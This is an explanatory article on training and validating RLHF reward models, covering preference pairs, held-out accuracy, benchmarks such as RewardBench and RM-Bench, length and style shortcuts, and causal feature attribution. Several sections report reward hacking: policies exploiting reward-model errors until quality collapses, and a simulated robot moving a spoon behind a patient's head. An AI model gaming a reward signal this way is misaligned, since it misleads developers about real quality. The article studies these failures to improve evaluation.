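# Validating reward models by the features behind their scores

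## What a reward model is and how it is usually validated

A reward model is a neural network, nearly always built from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, called the reward, representing how good the response is. Developers want language models to be helpful, but nobody knows how to write helpfulness as a formula. So they collect judgements about particular responses, train a reward model on those judgements, and use it to score the many responses that no person will read. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

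### Preference pairs

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Suppose the prompt asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mont Blanc. One response gives about 84 °C and explains, in thirty words, that air pressure there is little more than half its value at sea level. The other gives 100 °C, in six words. An annotator picks the first.

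*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how preference data is usually collected. Annotators see a prompt and, most often, two responses. They mark a win, a loss or a tie, or grade the strength of their preference on a scale. Some projects ask them to rank several responses instead. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people ranked between four and nine responses per prompt for OpenAI's InstructGPT project; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only "chosen" and "rejected", so a pair looks the same in the data whether the annotator found one response far better or barely better than the other.

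Human judgements cost money, so many developers have a language model do the labelling. This judge receives written instructions, the prompt and the two responses, and returns a verdict. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge is to consider accuracy and level of detail, among other things, and not to let response length influence the verdict. More detail usually means more words, so these two instructions often conflict. For mathematics and code, a program can often supply the label by comparing final answers or running tests.

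### Training on the pairs

To turn labels into scores, developers use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one and r for the reward. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that y⁺ wins at

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = e^r(x, y⁺) / (e^r(x, y⁺) + e^r(x, y⁻)) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(x, y⁺) gives the second form. Training then minimises, over all pairs, the loss

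−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the network takes the prompt and response together as input, and only its output at the last token (the last word-piece of the text) is used as the reward.

Suppose the model scores the long Mont Blanc response 1.8 and the short one 0.6. The difference between the two rewards, called the margin, is 1.2. Since σ(1.2) is about 0.77, the model gives the long response a 77 per cent chance of being preferred. The annotator did prefer it, so the loss is −log 0.77, or 0.26. If the annotator had picked the short response, the loss would have been −log 0.23, or 1.46. Each training step widens the margin in favour of the response the annotator chose. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the other outcome,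 here 0.23. At a margin of 4 this falls to about 0.02, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin change it very little.

A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair, so adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. The added constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A reward of 1.8 for a fact about boiling water and a reward of 1.8 for a poem therefore need not mean equal quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

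### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which doesn't change any model weights. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning they do. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes responses, and the algorithm adjusts its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity to maximise as

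E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the expected reward minus a penalty, of weight λ, for drifting away from the policy as it stood before this stage. GRPO, a common algorithm for the purpose, samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Here too, what counts is how a response scores against its rivals on the same prompt.

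Both uses search for high scores, and such a search tends to find the reward model's mistakes. A reward can be treated as the true quality of a response plus an error. A response can score highest because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and a wider search is likely to include more large errors. Suppose that 5 per cent of a policy's responses contain a phrase that the reward model overrates so badly that they score higher than every response without it. In a random pair of responses, exactly one has the phrase 9.5 per cent of the time, so the flaw can spoil at most 9.5 per cent of such comparisons. But the highest-scoring of sixteen random responses has the phrase 56 per cent of the time, and the highest-scoring of sixty-four has it 96 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning strengthens the effect further because it makes the phrase more common in the policy's responses.

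Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward without a matching improvement in quality. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives an example of quality falling under continued training. One policy rose to 803 on the study's "Gold" Elo rating, a type of score also used in chess, then fell to 501 by training step 460. At that same step, a policy whose reward model had received no special training was at 542. The fall is consistent with the policy having begun to exploit errors in the reward, though the ratings alone don't identify the errors.

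### Scalar, multi-objective and generative models

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, a single network that outputs one number without an explanation. A multi-objective reward model scores several qualities separately and then combines the scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) covers a version in which a rubric lists criteria for each prompt, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores on those criteria. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its judgement, often after some reasoning, much as a language-model judge does. Developers may train it for the task or only prompt it.

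Among developers who publish their methods, generative reward models have become common in 2026 for tasks that no program can check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing conventional scalar reward models on such tasks with rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a generative model that reasons about two responses, scores the helpfulness of each and then ranks them. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, trained outcome models and generative models, on the grounds that generative models are harder to exploit but noisier. Scalar models are still used. For example, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trains its chat policies against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available scalar model.

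Whether scalar or generative reward models rank responses better depends on their size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that scalar models rank better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but they gain little even at 70 billion, while generative models improve a good deal between 7 and 32 billion. An advantage in ranking does not always carry over fully to training. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative model on the same preference pairs, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter language model. The generative model was clearly better at ranking, but most of its advantage disappeared when it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

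Part of the trouble, according to Wang and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, while a generative model naturally produces a comparison. Developers turn comparisons into numbers in various ways. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for instance, has its generative model compare each response with a fixed reference and converts the model's confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate. Since the written judgement becomes a score, we can examine which features affect it, as we can with any other score.

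### Held-out accuracy and the two RewardBenches

To validate a reward model, developers usually set some preference pairs aside before training and count how often the model ranks them as the labels do. For N such pairs, held-out accuracy is

acc(r) = (1/N) · #{i : r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) > r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)},

where # counts the pairs that satisfy the condition. The Mont Blanc pair counts as a success at a margin of 1.2 and would count just the same at 0.01. Razin and colleagues define accuracy a little differently, as agreement with the ranking by a "ground truth reward", an unknown function that encodes what people actually want. Nobody can compute that function, and in practice the labels stand in for it.

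The labels may be poor stand-ins. Lambert and colleagues point out that accuracy on the older test sets tops out between 60 and 70 per cent, because annotators disagree with one another. Their benchmark, RewardBench, therefore consists of pairs in which one response is better for a reason that someone can verify. It has 2,985 of them in four sections:

- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets responses from a strong model against responses from a weaker one.
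- Chat Hard (456) includes rejected responses that look good but answer a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740) covers requests that a model should refuse, along with harmless ones that merely contain alarming words.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code and correct mathematical solutions with faulty ones.

A fifth section, Prior Sets, adds about 17,200 pairs from older collections and has half the weight of each of the others in the final score. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The leading open model in the paper, the multi-objective ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on Chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard.

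*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most of its prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In five of the six domains, the reward model has to score the one right response above three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of guessing to 25 per cent.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models, which must agree |
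| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A checking program |
| Math | 183 | Its result is correct | Majority vote, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It declines where declining is correct | A language model with rubrics |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt as written | The set-up: wrong responses answer a reworded prompt |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | The researchers, by hand |

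Ties is scored differently. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score every correct answer, such as "red" or "green", above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

Scores on the new benchmark run about 20 points lower. ArmoRM, for example, dropped from 89.0 to 66.5. Some of any such drop comes from the format, since random guessing earns 25 points less. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, had the highest score in the paper at 77.2, and a 27-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a reward model scored 76.7. Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models each pick the best of sixteen responses on seven other tests, and the quality of the picks correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87.

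### Feature, construct, instrument

Accuracy measures how often a model agrees with the labels. Explaining why it agrees requires three more terms. A feature is a property of a response, such as its length, politeness or factual correctness. The construct, a term from psychological testing, is the quality the reward is meant to measure, such as helpfulness. The instrument is the procedure that produces the labels. It can be a pool of annotators with their instructions, a language-model judge with its prompt, or a program that checks answers.

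In the Mont Blanc pair, the construct is helpfulness and the instrument is the annotator. The responses differ in at least two features, since the better one is correct and also 24 words longer. The label records that the annotator chose it, but not why. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the reward comes to represent whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system was using. A careful annotator judges by the temperature, but a hurried one may take length as a sign of effort. A different instrument may or may not favor length in the same way.

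In practice, developers watch response length. *Step 3.5 Flash* builds a length penalty into its generative reward model to stop responses from growing during training. But growth alone doesn't prove that a reward model favours long responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that responses grew rapidly during RLHF, but most of the growth was in the policy's reasoning, which wasn't part of the reward model's input.

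Two hypothetical reward models could produce the same margin on the Mont Blanc pair for different reasons. One adds 1.2 to the score for the correct temperature and ignores length. The other ignores the temperature and adds 0.05 per word, which also comes to 1.2 for the better response's 24 extra words. Both models give the same probability of 77 per cent and the same loss, and both count as successes. If the better response is also the longer one in most of the other pairs, including held-out ones, the two models will agree with the labels and with each other on most of the pairs used to test them.

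Reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of very different quality. *R-Align* (2026) trained a policy against each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had comparable results on three standard benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained against RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following. Benchmark accuracy may therefore fail to distinguish reward models that agree with the same labels for different reasons.

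## What held-out accuracy shows and what it leaves open

A high held-out accuracy does rule some things out. A reward model that ranks 90 per cent of unseen pairs as the labels do has not simply memorised its training pairs, and its scores carry information about whatever the labels record. Accuracy leaves open which rule produces the scores. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so a feature that predicts the label in one set also predicts it in the other.
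2. Several scoring rules exploit these correlations equally well, and some of them ignore the construct.
3. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning produce responses in which the correlations no longer hold.
4. Held-out accuracy therefore does not identify the model's rule, and cannot tell us how the model will score the responses that optimisation produces.

When training and held-out data share the same correlations, different rules can predict preferences equally well, so held-out accuracy doesn't identify which rule a reward model has learned. This would hardly matter if the correlations always held, because the different rules would still rank responses equally well.

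### A hundred pairs

Suppose the longer response is better in 80 of 100 held-out pairs. Model A scores responses by quality and gets 80 per cent of pairs right, whatever the lengths, so it is right on 64 of the 80 pairs where the longer response is better and on 16 of the other 20. Model B always gives the longer response the higher score, so it is right on all of the 80 and none of the 20. Both models have a held-out accuracy of 80 per cent.

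| Test pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The original 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Pairs of equal length | 80% | 50% |
| Pairs in which the shorter response is always better | 80% | 0% |

On pairs of equal length B has nothing to go on and does as well as a coin.

Collecting more pairs from the same source, even a million, would only confirm that both models score 80 per cent. We can distinguish the models by splitting the existing pairs according to whether the longer or shorter response is better. A scores 80 per cent on both groups, while B scores 100 per cent when the longer response is better and 0 when the shorter one is. But somebody has to think of checking length, and the data must contain pairs in which the shorter response is better. Comparing the models' choices directly also reveals a difference, since they pick different responses in 32 of the 100 pairs despite having the same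 overall accuracy.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, state the general case. They divide what a model can extract from a prompt and response into spurious attributes, z_s, and features that carry the desired traits, z_g. The right reward depends on z_g alone. Now suppose that new data has the same distribution of z_g, but z_s no longer goes along with the chosen response. For a model that relied on z_s,

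P_new[r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)] ≪ P_train[r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)],

where ≪ means "much less than". For model B on pairs of equal length, this is 50 per cent against 80. The definition assumes that we can sort features cleanly into the two groups. With length that is doubtful, because a response that explains more is usually longer and may well be better for it.

### Do held-out pairs share the training correlations?

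If a developer shuffles one collection of pairs and sets a tenth of it aside, a shortcut that predicts the labels in the training pairs will also predict them in the held-out pairs, because both come from the same collection. The shortcut may not carry over to a benchmark, whose pairs come from elsewhere. It can raise a benchmark score only if it predicts the benchmark's labels, and anyone can check this by trying to guess the labels from the form of the responses alone.

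Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran this check on five public label sets. Their paper is mainly about whether language-model judges respond to edits that should change a verdict, but it also audits the labels against which people validate judges and reward models. The surface-only predictors use such things as token counts, short runs of characters, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. None of them has any means of checking a fact. Four of the sets consist of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time:

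| Label set | Pairs | Labels guessed from form alone |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |

The fifth set, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single responses. Agreement there was only 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, agreement was 0.35 for the MT-Bench result and 0.25 for the two RewardBench results, well above chance but far from fully accounting for the labels.

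RewardBench's length control seems to have backfired. According to Chen and colleagues, its design keeps chosen responses from being longer than rejected ones, so that a model can't score well by favouring long responses. In the released data, the chosen response is still longer in 40.3 per cent of pairs, so the constraint evidently does not hold for every pair. In the other 59.7 per cent, choosing the shorter response gives the right answer, so a reward model that favours short responses would gain from this whatever the responses said.

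How damaging such a figure is depends on how well reward models do on the same set. A predictor that uses only surface form fails on 37.6 per cent of the pairs in RewardBench. A reward model with 95 per cent accuracy fails on 5 per cent, so on at least 32.6 per cent of all pairs, it succeeds where the surface-only predictor fails. On those pairs it must be using something else, either the content or a subtler shortcut. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the "validation power" of a label set, which is the rate at which humans agree with the labels minus the rate at which the best surface-only predictor does. If the difference is near zero, even a judge's high agreement with the labels is uninformative.

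When accuracy is measured against human votes, a model that goes by length can do about as well as a large reward model. The website Chatbot Arena shows people answers from two anonymous language models and asks which is better. Its operator, LMArena, built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), partly from those votes. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports results for a real counterpart of model B, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel that goes by length. On votes about hard prompts, it agreed with people 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has 340 billion parameters, and 68.6 for the best entry, an ensemble of language-model judges. PPE also has pairs in which a program can verify that one response is correct and the other is not. On those, NaiveVerbosityModel scored 46 per cent and Nemotron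 61.

The labels may still be right. People may vote for longer answers because they like length or because the longer answers were better, and a surface-only predictor can't distinguish these explanations. Chen and colleagues had expected human votes to be harder to predict from form than labels determined by how a pair was built. The MT-Bench result contradicted this, and they leave open whether their account is incomplete or human preference there is largely a preference for length. They also found that a surface-only predictor fitted to one label set did poorly on another, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.157 and 0.109 in the only two combinations they could test. Much of what the predictor exploits is therefore specific to one set, and a reward model trained on other data would gain little from it. The premise holds fully for held-out data split from the same collection as the training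 data, but only partly for a benchmark built separately.

### Do real reward models follow rival rules?

Models A and B show that rival rules are possible, but trained reward models might all resemble A. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by breaking the link between style and correctness. It contains a right and a wrong response to each of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both, so the wrong response can't be identified by the habits of a weaker author. For the general-knowledge prompts, GPT-4o inserted factual errors, which human annotators then checked.

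Each response exists in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in the three "normal" comparisons. The right response has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" ones, and the wrong response has it in the three "hard" ones.

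In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a reward of 4.48 to the correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to a wrong version with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 when the wrong version also had a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

The table compares four models from the study with what models A and B would score, if B always preferred the more elaborate style.

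| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, judging content | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B, judging style | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

RM-Mistral-7B and SOLAR are half a point apart in accuracy on style-matched pairs, so we would have called them equivalent from those pairs alone. In the hard setting they are 34.5 points apart, because RM-Mistral-7B scores elaborate responses higher and SOLAR, if anything, scores plain ones higher.

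Skywork had the best average of the nearly 40 models tested in October 2024. Its 46.6 per cent in the hard setting is worse than guessing, as Liu and colleagues stress, but a model that went by style alone would have scored 0. Skywork responds to both content and style, and converting its accuracies to log-odds (the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones) gives a rough idea of the proportions. The log-odds are 2.09 when style favours the correct answer, 1.08 when it favours neither, and −0.14 when it favours the wrong one. Style therefore adds about 1.0 or subtracts about 1.2, so on this scale an elaborate style counts for about as much as being correct. Accuracy varies widely by subject, though, and in the hard setting Skywork scored 28.4 per cent on mathematics and 30.7 on code.

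The responses differ in content as well as style. The short general-knowledge responses average 40 tokens and the long plain ones 351, so the long ones also contain more information, which may explain some of the preference. Formatting does account for part of the effect. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) suppressed ten latent features (directions inside the network) that respond to Markdown, and accuracy in the hard setting rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

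We can also read the reasons that generative reward models give. *R-Align* uses "spurious correctness" for a verdict that matches the label but whose rationale misses the deciding factor. In its example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response offers comfort and advice, and the other is a cold paragraph on the physiology of anxiety. The reward model picks the comforting response, but its stated reason is that the response has a bulleted list.

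RRM-32B, the generative model whose policy collapsed in the previous section, and Qwen3-14B differ in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any of the three benchmarks. The share of correct verdicts with unsound rationales differs much more:

| Benchmark | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Training on labels can increase both accuracy and the share of unsound rationales. Further training that rewarded Qwen3-14B only for the right verdict raised its accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points on the three benchmarks, but it also raised the share of unsound rationales, to 46.9, 29.0 and 45.7 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-8B showed no such clear pattern.

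These percentages depend heavily on Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference rationales and also judged whether each reward model's rationale matched them. Gemini-3-Pro's own verdicts had the lowest rates of spurious correctness, between 1.6 and 5.6 per cent, as one would expect if the measure partly reflects how closely a rationale resembles Gemini's own. *R-Align* reports checking Gemini's judgements against human annotators, which helps, but a written rationale may not be what produced the verdict. Comparing two reward models is also not enough to establish that unsound rationales caused the collapse, because the models may differ in other ways that affect training, such as how widely their scores vary across a policy's responses.

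### Does optimisation break the correlations?

The clearest demonstration uses simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 pairs of robot movements. They labeled the pairs using a known reward function, so they could check the results against the true reward, which nobody can do for helpfulness. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true one.

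| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The researchers scored both policies with the learned reward to test whether reinforcement learning had failed to find good behaviour. In the feeding task, the policy that often failed scored 277 and the one that nearly always succeeded scored 124, which ruled out that explanation.

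The feeding robot also shows how the correlation broke. In the training data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. If d is the spoon's position relative to the mouth along that line, positive in front of the face and negative behind it, then a good reward falls as the distance |d| grows, but the learned reward fell as d grew. The two rules rank movements identically while the spoon is in front of the face, but the learned rule scores a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the mouth. Reinforcement learning moved the spoon behind the head. Deleting irrelevant features from the model's input would not have fixed this, because the reward should depend on position relative to the mouth.

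Tien and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward was from the true reward. When they added noise to the preference labels, the learned rewards were closer to the true reward on situations in the reward model's training data, but further from it on situations that the policies reached. Validation accuracy did not reveal this problem, and some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent.

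The networks were tiny by today's standards and did not process language, so these experiments show that the failure can happen but provide little evidence of how often it happens in language models. The collapsed policy in *R-Align* is a closer case, but its cause is less certain. A similar confusion can arise even when the true reward is available throughout training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents may learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

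How much the correlations break depends on how far optimization moves the outputs from what the original policy would have written. Best-of-4 selection stays close, while long reinforcement learning can move far away. RLHF normally penalizes drift from the original policy, which should limit the damage. Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty, on divergence from the reward model's training data, and the policy got worse. They attributed this to the extra network that estimated the divergence, which the policy could also exploit. RLHF's penalty needs no such network, so their result doesn't directly apply to it.

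### Harder benchmarks and results after training

Accuracy is more informative when the test set is harder. A model like B fails if the test pairs set style against correctness, and RM-Bench shows that such pairs can be built. But this removes the shared correlations only for features that the designers thought to control. Models that follow different scoring rules can still have the same accuracy if those rules differ only on other features.

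A harder benchmark can still contain shortcuts. RewardBench 2 is much harder than its predecessor, but Chen and colleagues could guess the labels from form alone equally well on both. Their guesses were much closer to chance on RM-Bench, and they attribute this to its three styles per response.

The other defence is that accuracy predicts the quality of the language model after training, which is what developers care about. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), the study behind PPE, tested this with nine well-known reward models and one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model generated sixteen responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all the responses. For each prompt, the reward model's highest-scoring response became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. The researchers then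 trained nine copies of the language model, one for each reward model, on the resulting pairs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from a fixed set of pairs without generating new responses. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

Accuracy predicted the final ranking better than any other measure tried on human preference data, with a correlation of 0.77. Reward models that agreed with people more often on old responses tended to produce language models that people liked better. This weakens the premise about broken correlations, at least for this kind of training.

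However, the choice of test pairs mattered a great deal. Among these top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome. Four of the nine copies ended up rated slightly below the untrained language model, though within the margin of error. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results after training, against 0.21 for RewardBench, but with only four reward models and a p-value of 0.07. The correlation of 0.77 also comes from a small sample, and with nine models its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95.

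The PPE result does not refute the premise about rival rules. Both the test labels and the final ranking came from Chatbot Arena votes, so a reward model that favored long answers, as the voters did, would do well on both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for style, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy on verifiable answers did not change. They had benchmark results for NaiveVerbosityModel but did not train a language model against it, so we don't know whether its respectable accuracy on human votes would have misled them.

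They also found that a reward model's results on its weaker categories of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They think this is because a language model in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. If so, average accuracy hides the failures that matter most. DPO limits how far the language model can exploit such weaknesses, because all the responses come from the model as it was before training. Frick and colleagues warn that online reinforcement learning, where the language model keeps writing new responses, may require different qualities in a reward model.

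## What it means for a feature to support a score

Reward models with the same accuracy can follow different rules, so to learn what a particular model responds to, we have to look at individual features. Suppose someone says that a model's scores depend on politeness. The claim can mean at least four things:

1. Decodability: we can tell whether a response is polite from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to the score.
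2. Correlation: polite responses score higher, or lower, on average.
3. Causal effect: if we make a response more polite and change nothing else, its score changes.
4. Mediation: the network has an internal representation of politeness, and the score changes because that representation does.

None of these claims implies a later one.

### Where the claims come apart

The hypothetical reward model that adds 0.05 per word and ignores everything else probably still has activations, like those of any language model, that carry enough information about tone for us to tell polite responses from rude ones. But replacing "Fine" with "Gladly" leaves the word count and the score unchanged. If polite responses in a sample are the same length as the others on average, politeness doesn't correlate with the score. Real networks also hold information they don't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020)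 trained networks on data in which one property was random noise unrelated to the task, and a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) still recovered the property considerably better than chance. To test whether a network uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes it from the activations and measures how the network's behaviour changes.

A feature can correlate with a reward model's score without affecting it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) added typos only to film reviews beginning with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with a reward model. The reviews beginning with a vowel scored lower on average, and the gap grew with the share of misspelt words, though the first letter itself presumably has no effect on the score. Conversely, if a model rewards politeness but the polite responses in a sample contain more errors, the two effects may cancel and leave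 no correlation between politeness and score.

Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the score for each "please", "thanks" or "gladly". Making a response more polite will probably add such words and raise the score, so politeness has a causal effect on it. But the network only has to detect three words. A courteous response without them gets no increase, while "thanks for nothing" gets 0.3. A probe might even decode politeness from the three word detectors, although the model doesn't use a representation of politeness to compute the score. Showing that such a representation mediates the effect requires tests inside the network, and different tests can give conflicting results. On two reward models, *reward-lens* (2026) found that dividing the score linearly among components did not predict which components had a causal influence on it.

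### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose that headings and bulleted lists always appear together in a set of responses, and that responses with both score 2 points higher. Headings may be worth 2 points and lists nothing, or each may be worth 1, or headings may be worth 3 and lists −1. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which is true, so somebody has to write responses with headings and no lists. Other features, such as the number of characters and the number of tokens, are hard to separate even on purpose, but it matters little which of those two the score depends on.

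Further difficulties arise when the effect of one feature depends on another. This table gives the score of a response under three rules, each involving two features, A and B:

| Rule | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| They have to match | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a reward model adds 2 points if a response contains a warning about side effects, a referral to a doctor, or both. When a response contains both, deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, but deleting both lowers the score by 2 points. Testing the features one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither matters. A feature should count as having a causal effect if changing it changes the score under some setting of the other features, even if it doesn't in the response as it stands.

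When a score depends on two features being present together, testing them one at a time overstates their combined effect. If a quotation adds 2 points only when its source accompanies it, deleting either one lowers the score by 2 points. Adding the two effects gives 4 points, twice what the response gained from them.

For the matching rule, let A be a formal response and B a formal prompt. Making a response more formal raises its score by 2 points for formal prompts and lowers it by 2 points for casual ones. If half the prompts are formal, the average effect is zero.

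*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* holds that which qualities matter to a preference, and how much, depends on the prompt and the two responses being compared. On that view, a single weight per feature can at best be an average over many situations.

Correctness poses a different problem, because nobody can make a response wrong without changing its content. Changing 84 °C to 100 °C in the Mont Blanc response makes it wrong, but the reward model may score the new number differently for some other reason. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* gives a shorter example, in which the prompt asks for the capital of Italy and the response "Rome" gets the highest reward. Extending it to "Rome, GA", a town in Georgia, lowers the reward, as does adding that Rome is also known as the City of Love. But correctly adding that it is also known as the Eternal City lowers the reward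 at first too, and the reward then only partly recovers. Some of the penalty for a false addition may therefore be a penalty for adding anything.

One way round this is to leave the responses alone and change the question. At sea level, 100 °C is right and 84 °C is wrong. We can then compute

[r(summit, 84) − r(summit, 100)] − [r(sea level, 84) − r(sea level, 100)].

Any general preference for one number over the other cancels out, as does any arbitrary constant the reward model may add for each prompt. The remainder depends on how well the answer fits the question. But the remainder could still come from a crude association between mountains and lower numbers, so we would want many such questions.

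Vaguer features, such as helpfulness, have the same looseness. Reber and colleagues point out that an instruction to make a response more helpful will produce different edits from an instruction to make it more helpful by adding relevant information. To claim that helpfulness has a causal effect, we have to say which change in helpfulness we mean.

### Mean differences and regression

Most studies start with correlation, because it needs only scores and labels. Let R be the reward, and let W be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest estimate is the difference in mean reward,

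E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0].

A feature's correlation with the score can mislead when the score doesn't depend on that feature. Suppose two language models write 100 responses each. The stronger one always thanks the user and gets 80 answers right, while the weaker one never does and gets 20 right. A reward model gives 3 points to every correct response and 1 point to every wrong one, whether or not it thanks the user.

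| | Correct | Wrong | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks the user | 80 responses, 3 points each | 20 responses, 1 point each | 2.6 |
| Does not | 20 responses, 3 points each | 80 responses, 1 point each | 1.4 |

The difference in means is 1.2, so thanking the user appears to be worth more than a point. Correctness is a confounder here: it raises the score and tends to accompany the thanks. Regression deals with a confounder by including it:

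R = β₀ + β₁ · thanks + β₂ · correct + error.

Each feature's coefficient estimates how much the score differs between responses that differ in that feature but match on the others in the regression. β₁ is 1.2 when thanks is the only feature. When we add correctness, β₂ is 2 and β₁ falls to 0, as we would hope, since the table shows that correct responses score 3 with or without thanks.

This works only if correctness has been labelled accurately. When a confounder is measured with error, the regression attributes part of its effect to the features correlated with it. Suppose the labeller gets correctness wrong for 10 per cent of the responses in each of the four groups. Then β₁ is 0.56 and β₂ is 1.33. With 20 per cent wrong, both coefficients are 0.88, so thanks appear to affect the score as much as correctness does, even though they have no effect.

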